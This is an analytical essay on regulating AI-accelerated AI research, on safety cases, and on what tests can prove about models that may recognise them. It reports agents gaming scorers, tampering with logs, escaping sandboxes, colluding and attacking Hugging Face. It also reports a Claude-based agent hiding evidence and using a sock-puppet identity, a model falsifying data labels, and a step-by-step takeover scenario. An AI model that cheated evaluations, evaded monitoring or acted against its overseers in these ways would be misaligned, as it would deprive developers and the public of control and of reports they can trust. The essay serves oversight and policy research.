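Better evidence about one company came seven weeks later, on 5 November 2026, when METR published its findings from 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. Infobae's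 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In September, Anthropic had reported no acceleration near its own twofold line, and that picture now needs correcting. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone accounts for about 1.7-fold, which falls short of the line by less than the margin of error. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line.

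METR's finding doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. After a year, a company that has moved once to a faster, steady pace looks much the same as one whose progress will keep accelerating. METR's range is also wide, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and had no confidence in this conclusion.

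The staff polls are a reason to keep monitoring for acceleration. Employees with Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and individual productivity gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. But if the doubling alone is accurate, it would meet the 15% condition unless the newer model scored more than about five points higher than Mythos 5. The latest step between models could therefore be strong enough to sustain acceleration, even though the two-year average was not.

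Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in a few subjects than across the board. AI might improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other tasks with answers that a computer can check, while making slow progress in messier work. The economy would then change less than test scores. Regulators would still have reason to worry about control, because a model that is very good at software is likely to be good at breaking into computers, even if it lacks business judgement.

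### What a regulator could ask to see

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could produce to narrow the uncertainty, and a regulator could require at least these:

- **Efficiency:** how much computing power the company needs to reach a fixed level of ability, at several scales and across all stages of training, compared with a year earlier.
- **Research inputs:** how much the company spends on researchers, experiments and running AI models for research. Almost no public data exist on the last of these. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.
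- **AI's contribution:** the share of technical advances that AI produced, and the results of trials in which some teams get a better model and others don't.
- **Bottlenecks:** managers' estimates of how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Even good data would leave a large error in the estimate of r. If the true value is 1 and the regulator knows the growth of efficiency and the growth of research effort to within 20% each, its estimate could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5. Each doubling takes 41% longer than the last at the low end of that range and 21% less time at the high end. The method also assumes steady growth, which an intelligence explosion would end.

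Once AI does nearly all the research, a regulator could instead time how long each doubling in efficiency takes. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 months if r is 1.2 and 5.4 months if r is 0.7, a difference that should be visible in a company's records. But if the choice is between 1.05 and 0.95, the second doublings differ by little more than a week. Efficiency will also have risen fourfold by the time the regulator has timed two doublings. The regulator could therefore identify a clear explosion or a clear slowdown, but couldn't settle the cases close to 1, where current estimates cluster. Waiting for proof that progress won't run away would probably take a long time.

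In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish much of the information a regulator would need, including how far they have automated their research. They would leave most of it to voluntary disclosure and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. METR's experience suggests that voluntary publication won't be enough. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

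McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for acceleration could help cause it. But that is a reason not to publish the evidence, and a regulator could still receive it in confidence.

### A waiting period between models

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a limit that doesn't depend on measuring r. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between routine uses of AI, such as writing data-filtering code, and the full self-improvement he would forbid. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

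Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately being used to develop its successor.

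A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, a 90-day wait four, and a 14-day wait 26. These limits assume that training takes no time, but it actually takes weeks or months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a limit of 26 a year is far above its current rate. The limits apply only to chains in which each model helps build the next, and a company can still develop new models during the wait with help from its older ones.

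A waiting period doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last. If each generation doubles efficiency, six generations in a year raise it 64-fold, but if each increases it tenfold, they raise it a million-fold. The rule might even encourage larger steps, because the delay is the same after a small improvement as after a large one, which gives a company a reason to combine several improvements in one model. A company that prefers small steps can argue that no single model was "significantly" more capable than the last.

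In the example with r at 1.2, such a limit might not take effect until late. Suppose the company trains one new model for each doubling of efficiency. A 60-day wait would start to limit the pace of doublings in month 20, when they begin to come less than 60 days apart and efficiency has already risen 128-fold. A 14-day wait would do so in month 33, four months before the formula breaks down. Until then, the wait would still delay the company somewhat, because it would have to keep using the previous model. If the new model would do research twice as fast, the company would lose about 30 days of progress per generation with a 60-day wait, and about a week with a 14-day wait.

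Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes a similar calculation to attack Anthropic's trial. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. He calls this assumption optimistic, since it might take fewer generations. He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If the older models keep working at half the speed of the new one, the gain is only 42 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would give 12 to 18 months by his method, but he objects that Anthropic won't adopt them unless its competitors do too. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do, and preferably abandon the project.

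Some politicians share his view that slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If the sixth generation is fatal, not building it is better than reaching it three months later.

Amodei can reasonably answer that Häggström counts only the days and ignores what people could do with them. During a wait, testers can examine a model before it has influenced its successor. If they find that it falsifies results, the company can keep it away from the next training run, which is much easier than finding out afterwards what it did there. Such a discovery could change the whole course of development, and the value of the wait would then depend little on its length. The 14-day trial might also show rivals and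 legislators that a company can work under such a rule.

That answer works only if the wait is long enough for a proper investigation and the company has to act on the result. METR needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic's pace of research, so a 90-day wait would allow an investigation of that length, but a 14-day wait would allow little more than a standard set of tests. A wait that ends on a fixed date, whatever the testers have found, only delays development. A regulator could set a minimum of 60 or 90 days, extend the wait until the developer has answered specific questions about the model, and base permission to continue on the answers.

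Anthropic's exemption for safety research creates a further difficulty. The trial restricts only research on capabilities, so the company can use a new model for safety research from the first day. This is reasonable because the newest model may be the best tool for finding flaws in itself and in others, but much research serves both purposes. A better method of checking a model's answers can expose bad behaviour and also provide a training signal that makes the next model more capable. Under a voluntary trial, someone at the company decides which kind of research a project is. The exemption also lets a model that nobody has fully tested work on the experiments meant to establish whether models are safe.

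### What human approval would have to involve

Clymer and colleagues had this kind of sabotage in mind when they proposed four minimum safeguards in 2025. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They were responding to the Beijing red line, which requires explicit human approval for self-improvement. The safeguards can be read as describing what people must know and be able to do for that approval to be meaningful.

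The first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached that point if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic may be close. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, giving up AI would cut the company's pace by almost 40%. Dismissing half the technical staff would cut it by at most half, and probably less, because computing power also contributes to research.

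The first safeguard is for developers to thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they believe them to be safe, even when AI agents do most of the work. This includes inspecting training data and checking experimental code for signs of sabotage. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An executive who approves a training run based on a summary by the model under review would not meet this standard.

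The second is the ability to see what agents do with the company's computing power. Developers should be able to detect an unauthorised training run, or large amounts of computing used to find ways around oversight. They should also have a plan for restricting suspicious agents and, if necessary, shutting them down. These measures have to work even if the agents try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

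The other two safeguards should be ready by the time agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little extra computing power or human help. Developers should promptly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only their own staff use. Governments could test those models continuously and interview technical staff, and they might need new legal powers to step in quickly. Developers should also have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing or copying the software, because no later decision by the company can hold back a self-improving model that has escaped.

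These safeguards fill much of the gap in the Beijing statement. Approval has to come from people who understand what they are approving, can check that agents are doing only what they are permitted to do, have informed the government, and can still withdraw their approval later. A waiting period would help people understand what they are approving by giving them time to catch up with the agents' work.

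Clymer and colleagues don't offer a usable legal test, however. They describe their thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers for action, and they don't say how to measure thorough understanding. A regulator could try an oral examination, selecting decisions at random from a recent training run and asking the responsible employees to explain them without AI assistance. If AI makes those employees several times as productive, each of them is responsible for several times as many decisions, and at some point they will no longer be able to explain them. The company would then have to slow its research down or hire more people to understand it. Clymer and colleagues also wrote in April 2025 that most of the necessary practices take more than two years to put in place, so a developer starting then would not have finished before the spring of 2027.

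### Moving research effort instead of stopping it

The Institute for Progress would rather change what companies work on. Fist and Khan responded to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked the government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Fist and Khan found good evidence that companies were moving towards full automation of AI research, but less evidence about how much this would accelerate progress or how dangerous it would be. They also stress that a slowdown could do harm, such as delaying new medical treatments, and they aren't certain that its benefits would outweigh that harm.

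Fist and colleagues therefore propose preparing now and acting only if necessary. Governments would first specify the thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. Fist and colleagues set five criteria for any intervention. It should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and do little damage if the danger proves unreal. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

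A waiting period does rather badly on the second criterion if it keeps a company's best model idle, whereas redirection lets the company keep selling and using what it has. Redirection also applies between models, not only just after them, so it better suits an acceleration that comes from many small improvements, none large enough to trigger a wait.

But moving a fixed share of research to safety would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Suppose a company moves half of its AI researchers and their computing power from capabilities to safety. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as long as it otherwise would, but the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, 2^(1/r − 1), stays the same, so the doublings still get faster if r is above 1. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling that would otherwise take four months, the formula would break down after about 73 months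 instead of 37. Those three extra years would be very valuable, and far more than Häggström's 84 days.

At this value of r, the company would have to cut the share it devotes to capabilities by about 11% with each doubling to hold the pace steady. After six doublings, the share would be half its starting level. The share would have to shrink faster if r were higher, so a regulator setting the schedule in advance would need to know r, which nobody can yet measure well. The regulator could instead adjust the share after each doubling based on how long it took, provided the company reported its progress honestly and the regulator could tell capabilities research from safety research.

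## What must a developer show to argue that a model will not take control?

To argue that its model won't take control, a developer has to know what taking control would involve. Paul Christiano gave one of the most detailed recent accounts of this in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and led safety work at the American government's AI testing centre until this year. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

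### How a takeover could unfold

In a text published with Wiblin, Christiano says that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems after a takeover would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

His account begins with ordinary training, and no one has to build a model that wants power. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) gives most of the sequence, and Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, adds detail on the later steps:

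1. Developers reward a model for high scores, and the model learns that cheating is sometimes the quickest way to get them.
2. Developers penalise the cheating they notice. Some models stop, but others learn to cheat in ways that are harder to notice.
3. The AI systems start to treat people as obstacles, because people might discover the cheating and interfere. The systems would be better off if people were distracted, or if they had hacked the tools that people rely on.
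4. The systems take control of a company, spread across the internet and absorb other companies.
5. They recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tries to shut them down, they create confusion about whether AI, the government or a technology company is to blame.
6. Their advantages accumulate until people can no longer take back control.

Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He stresses that this is a subjective opinion, not based on a quantitative model. El Diario de Sonora applies the estimate to a world with effective regulation, but in the lecture Christiano said he hoped the probability would be much lower in that case, though he still called the risk "exceptionally high".

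A developer needs to rule out only one step in this sequence, and the early steps are easier to test. Testers can give a model a chance to cheat and see what it does, but they can't give it a chance to seize a real company, so any claim about the later steps has to rest on indirect evidence. By that stage, the systems would also be working against the people collecting the evidence.

### What happened at Hugging Face

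Models have already taken some of the early steps. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyberattack ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents instead communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and got onto the internet. It says they then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

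OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

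The agents' goal matters for any later safety argument. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded a month later that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing answers makes one test result worthless, but a model that studies the scorer could fool it on other tests too, and developers use automatic scorers both to train models and to decide whether they are safe.

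The incident closely resembled the first two steps of Christiano's sequence. The agents cheated, then put far more effort into getting away with it than into the cheating. The incident also included a small-scale version of the fourth step. El Diario de Sonora reports from the lectures that within a week the agents had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. According to Christiano and Wiblin, the incident mainly lacked two things: agents that treated people as obstacles to overcome, and an ambition to take over completely. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

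A different model has shown the first of the missing elements. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's description of a test that the British AI Security Institute ran this year on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person maintaining the software got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, broke into an email account, and created a second identity that posed as a user and vouched for the code. This is a journalist's report of a lecture about someone else's test, so the details deserve some caution. The two cases also involved different companies' models, each trying to complete an assigned task, so they don't show one model doing everything. But a developer can no longer argue that current models don't treat people as obstacles.

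The independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face left out the period a regulator would most want to examine, when the agents developed the behaviour behind it. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of the investigators, quoted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, said the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". But outsiders examined only how the agents behaved after they had learned to break out, and must rely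 mostly on OpenAI's account of how they learned it.

OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. Even if that is right, it only supports a claim about customers' use of the models. The agents were running inside the company without those guardrails, and a developer would also be working inside the company when it used a model to build its successor.

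### How a safety case works

A safety case is meant to prevent developers from using evidence from one setting to support a claim about another. It consists of a claim, the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold, the evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and other fields (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

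The argument connecting the evidence to the main claim is the easiest part to leave out. If a model attempted no unapproved training runs in 10,000 test tasks, that result is evidence. The developer must still explain why those tasks resemble the work the model will do next month, and why a model that would attempt such a run during that work would also have attempted one during the tests. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom, so that a reviewer can see which claims lack support.

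Here is how a developer might build a short case that a model used internally for research will not start unapproved training runs.

The developer would first have to define its terms. "This model" means one version with a specified set of tools. "Used internally for research" might mean 2,000 copies working on one computing cluster for 90 days. A "training run" could be any job that changes a model's internal parameters and uses more than a stated amount of computing power, and "approved" could mean that a named employee has read the plan and consented to it. Each definition leaves something out. For example, if the threshold for computing power is high, the case permits any number of small unapproved runs.

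An unapproved run could come about in three ways. The model could start one itself, persuade an employee to approve a run that the employee doesn't understand, or turn an approved run into a different one. The developer needs a narrower claim to rule out each of these.

| Narrower claim | Evidence the developer could offer |
|---|---|
| The model will not start a run by itself | Records of what the model can access; outside testers' failed attempts to get round the limits; several months of activity logs |
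| Employees understand the runs they approve | Employees' explanations of a random sample of runs, given without AI help |
| Approved runs stay within their approval | A comparison of each run's code and computing power with its approved plan |

The case holds only if all three claims are true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If the developer is 95% confident in each claim and the claims are independent, it can be only about 86% confident in all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), which leaves roughly a one in seven chance that at least one is false. To be 99% confident in all three, it would need to be about 99.7% confident in each.

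Overlapping protections reduce the risk because more than one has to fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the limits on the model's access have a hole and a 5% chance that the model would look for one. If these were independent, the chance of both would be only 0.25%. But the July incident is a good reason to doubt that they are independent. The agents shared what they discovered, so a hole that one of them found was open to the others. The attempted tampering with logs also shows that the evidence can fail for the same reason as the protection. A developer that relies on activity logs therefore has to show that the model couldn't have altered them.

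The developer should also state when the case stops applying. It would no longer hold if the developer made a new version of the model, gave it new tools or ran more copies, or if anyone discovered a single unapproved run. Even a perfect case for this claim would not address most of Christiano's sequence, since a model could cheat on its tests or deceive its users without starting a training run. The developer would need a separate argument for each of those dangers.

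### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the measures around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. Clymer and his colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful.

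The simplest argument to understand and check is that the model is unable to take control. If a catastrophe requires an ability the model doesn't have, the model can't cause it. The developer needs evidence that the model fails at tasks easier than causing the catastrophe, even after skilled testers have given it extra training, good tools and plenty of time. The regulator doesn't have to work out the model's motives, unless the model is failing the tests on purpose.

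The argument that a model is unable to take control is the first to fail. It fails once the model passes the capability tests, which is more or less what crossing a red line means. A developer whose model has crossed the red line for automated research, for example, can't defend the model by claiming that it is unable to do research.

A developer might reply that its model has crossed only one line. A system could be excellent at research and still be unable to run a power station or hold together a conspiracy of human allies. This is reasonable, and for the models of late 2026 it is probably still the best argument against the last step in Christiano's sequence. People build and repair the machines that AI systems run on, and a system that displaced them now would probably not last long. But the argument may not hold for much longer. In an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano gave a one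 in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. A regulator that put the chance at even a tenth of that couldn't accept this argument for long, particularly from a company whose model is speeding up the research that would make the argument out of date.

The number of copies also matters. Most tests of ability measure what one agent can do, but hundreds of agents carried out the July attack by pooling their discoveries. A group might be able to do a task that one agent can't do alone. If a company plans to run thousands of copies of a model, its inability argument should therefore include tests of large groups. These tests are expensive and, as OpenAI discovered, carry some risk.

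In the second type of argument, control, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of harm but gives evidence that safeguards would stop it even if it tried to defeat them. This argument fails once the model can evade those safeguards and outwit the people who run them.

The developer's remaining option is to concede that the model could cause a catastrophe but argue that it is trustworthy and reliably wouldn't. A long record of good behaviour under observation can't establish this, because it fits both a model with the aims its developers intended and a model that pursues high scores and has learned that good behaviour earns them whenever someone is watching. To tell the two apart, the developer needs evidence that would differ between them, such as how the model behaves when it believes nobody will check, what researchers find when they examine its internal workings, and whether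 its training ever rewarded successful cheating.

Training records, the third kind of evidence, deserve more attention than they usually get because they are harder for a model to fake than its answers, provided the model didn't help write them. They can also count strongly against a developer. OpenAI concluded that the July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop. An argument that the research model was trustworthy would therefore have been false, and OpenAI would have to explain what it changed in training before arguing that a successor is trustworthy.

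Some methods measurably improve behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from more than 10% to less than 1% by training models to reason about written rules before acting. But if 1,200 agents each had one opportunity to scheme, a rate just under 1% would still mean about a dozen cases, which might be enough if the agents share their discoveries. The figure also comes from tests, and Gibbs quotes Christiano's warning that models can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

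It is hard to say at what level of ability this argument stops working. The argument becomes much weaker when a model can reliably distinguish tests from real use, and much weaker again when people can no longer judge whether its work is good. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Combining approaches should improve those odds. If three independent methods each had an even chance of working, at least one would work seven times out of eight. The developer would still have to find out which one had worked, and the methods are unlikely to be independent if they all rely on the same graders.

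Deferring to an AI adviser is meant for when people can no longer assess the evidence themselves. The developer would show that the adviser has a good record on questions people can check, then accept its judgement on those they can't. People trust human experts on much the same basis. But an adviser with a perfect record on checkable questions can still mislead people on the others. If its aims are in doubt, the adviser needs its own safety case.

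A developer could try to escape this regress by using as an adviser an older, weaker model that it understands better. The older model might be honest but unable to follow what the newer one is doing. A copy of the new model would follow it well, but copies of a model may side with one another, as the agents on the message board did. The argument therefore needs an adviser strong enough to understand the new model but weak enough for people to verify. Nobody has shown how wide that range is, or that it exists for a model much more capable than people. Patel reports that Christiano hopes AI systems will work out how to align their successors during the intelligence explosion. People would then be relying on AI advisers when they had the least time to check them.

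Past a red line, a developer must rely largely on arguments that the model is trustworthy. It can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability that defines the line, control measures work only up to a certain level of capability, and deferring to an AI adviser requires that the adviser itself be trustworthy. A developer can and should combine these types of argument, for example by claiming that a model is unable to recruit human allies and is trustworthy in its research. But the regulator will still have to judge what the model would do if it had the chance, which is much harder than judging what it can do.

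### A safety case for training

Most of this work concerns a finished model. Clymer and his co-authors focused on decisions to deploy, but thought that developers could adapt their method to decisions about continuing training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) also covers development, meaning designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident.

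This case is harder to make for training than for deployment because the model keeps changing. Testers can examine a finished model for as long as the regulator allows, but a case for the next month of training concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to use the latest partly trained version to argue what the model will become, and the argument gets weaker the further ahead it reaches. An unexpectedly large gain in ability could suddenly invalidate it.

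Regulators could approve training in short stages. At each stage, the developer would test the latest version, state how much more capable it expected the model to become, and justify continuing only up to that level. It would also name in advance the results that would stop the run, such as an agent reaching a system outside its sandbox. If the model improved faster than predicted, the approval would lapse even if nothing had gone wrong, because the evidence would be about a less capable model. How often to stop would depend on the pace of training, and each stop would take time and money.

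The stages would have to cover behaviour that the developer currently regards as a nuisance. Cheating in training environments is common enough that engineers could treat it as a scoring bug, fix the scorer and carry on. After July, a safety case would need to describe each such fix and give evidence that the model had stopped cheating and hadn't just switched to a method the new scorer misses. Christiano's first two steps describe exactly that switch.

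In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is securing its research infrastructure, improving its incident response, and monitoring more of its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer or act. It also plans alignment work at every phase of training. Most of these measures would support an argument about control. The alignment work could eventually support an argument about trustworthiness, but the developer would have to show that this work had changed what the model does. A list of improvements doesn't show that, and neither does the end of a pause in training, since a company may resume for other reasons.

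### Would a safety engineer accept these cases?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety at the University of York, doubt that much of what the AI literature calls a safety case deserves the name. Researchers justify AI safety cases partly by pointing out that the method has worked in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if researchers leave out the techniques that made the method work there.

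Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI developers write safety cases too late. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. AI developers tend to write theirs once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because they tested it and couldn't find a problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the case.

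Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers construct arguments. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Another paper suggests turning safety cases into hard standards, even though regulators adopted safety cases to avoid rigid rules. The literature is also unclear about what counts as a hazard. Clymer and his co-authors consider only catastrophes involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold.

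No one died in the Hugging Face incident, and by that standard the agents' cheating would have looked trivial in May. An ordinary hazard log, a running list of dangers and the action each requires, could still have included it. Someone at OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to remove, reduce or accept the hazard, and record the decision. We can't know whether this would have prevented the attack, and a log doesn't help if nobody with the power to stop the tests reads it. But according to Axios, part of OpenAI's trouble was that it had warnings and didn't act on them, and safety engineers designed these routines for such failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as saying that the industry's risk assessment and governance were probably too immature to detect when things were starting to go wrong.

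The incident also supports a suggestion by Feakins and colleagues that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter more for stronger models, because more depends on the people around a model when it is more capable and more opaque. They disagree with another group of AI researchers, whom they read as implying that such arguments matter only for weaker models.

Critics within AI safety doubt safety cases for different reasons. Greenblatt, before he investigated the July incident, argued that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree that a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that officials approve even though it has made no one safer. They think developers should gather evidence about risks throughout development and build the case from it. On this reading,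 Greenblatt's objection is to badly made safety cases, although a company with billions of dollars at stake will always be tempted to produce them.

To answer the criticism, a developer would start the case before training, with a list of hazards that includes ordinary cheating as well as catastrophe. It would record why it chose its training data and rewards, and which alternatives it rejected. Each hazard would have a named owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The developer would support every claim with an argument as well as evidence, and revise the case after each incident until it retired the model. Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case for two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and group the controls for each by whether they apply during development, at deployment or afterwards.

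None of these steps requires a scientific breakthrough, so a regulator could demand them now. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because an engineer can explain why a thicker turbine blade is less likely to break and calculate by how much, while an AI developer can record every training decision and still be unable to explain which of them made the model honest, or whether any did. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods used elsewhere will not work well on systems this complex and unpredictable. A developer that followed their advice would have a much better record of its choices and would find it harder to overlook a warning like those of May and June. But it would still have to rely largely on testing the model to establish the central claim, that a model able to take control wouldn't try.

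## What can tests prove about a model that may know it is being tested?

If a model is given 30,000 chances to misbehave and takes none of them, its developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 10,000 chances. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)^n probability of passing n trials in a row. That probability falls to about 5% when p equals 3/n, so a failure rate above 3/n is unlikely after n trials without a failure.

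A bound of 1 failure in 10,000 uses is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because it would still permit 100 failures over a million real uses. A company might tolerate 100 wrongly deleted files, but one successful takeover would be too many. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. The developer can learn about real use only from the other half, so it needs twice as many tests.

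| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| Half | 60,000 |
| 90% | 300,000 |
| 99% | 3 million |
| All | No number is enough |

The developer usually doesn't know which row it is in.

Large samples are still worth having. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo's prompts explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three puts the failure rate with those prompts below about 1 in 6,700, but that limit applies only when users explain the harm.

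### Why the rule fails for a takeover attempt

Every run of a model uses the same internal parameters. If training has produced a model that would act against its developers under a condition that no test includes, repeating the tests won't reveal it. 30,000 runs of one model therefore count as a single trial of whether the training method produces trustworthy models.

Failures in real use may not be independent either. A failure rate of 100 in a million could mean 100 unrelated mistakes over a year, which people can find and fix one at a time. It could also mean 100 copies of the model acting together in one afternoon, much as the agents did at Hugging Face.

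Making the tests representative is harder. A model that wanted control would do best to wait until an attempt was likely to succeed. Suppose it would act only if it put its chances above 90%. No responsible tester can offer it such an opportunity, so it would pass every test, whether there were 30,000 or 30 million. The developer's bound would be correct for situations like the tests, but it couldn't be used to predict what the model would do with a real opportunity to take control.

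Tests can still provide evidence of bad behavior. Lying about results, cheating a scorer and ignoring limits are common enough to measure, and people have good reason not to trust a model that often does these things. A single escape attempt can also refute a developer's claim that the model would never try to escape.

### Did Astra know that it was in a test?

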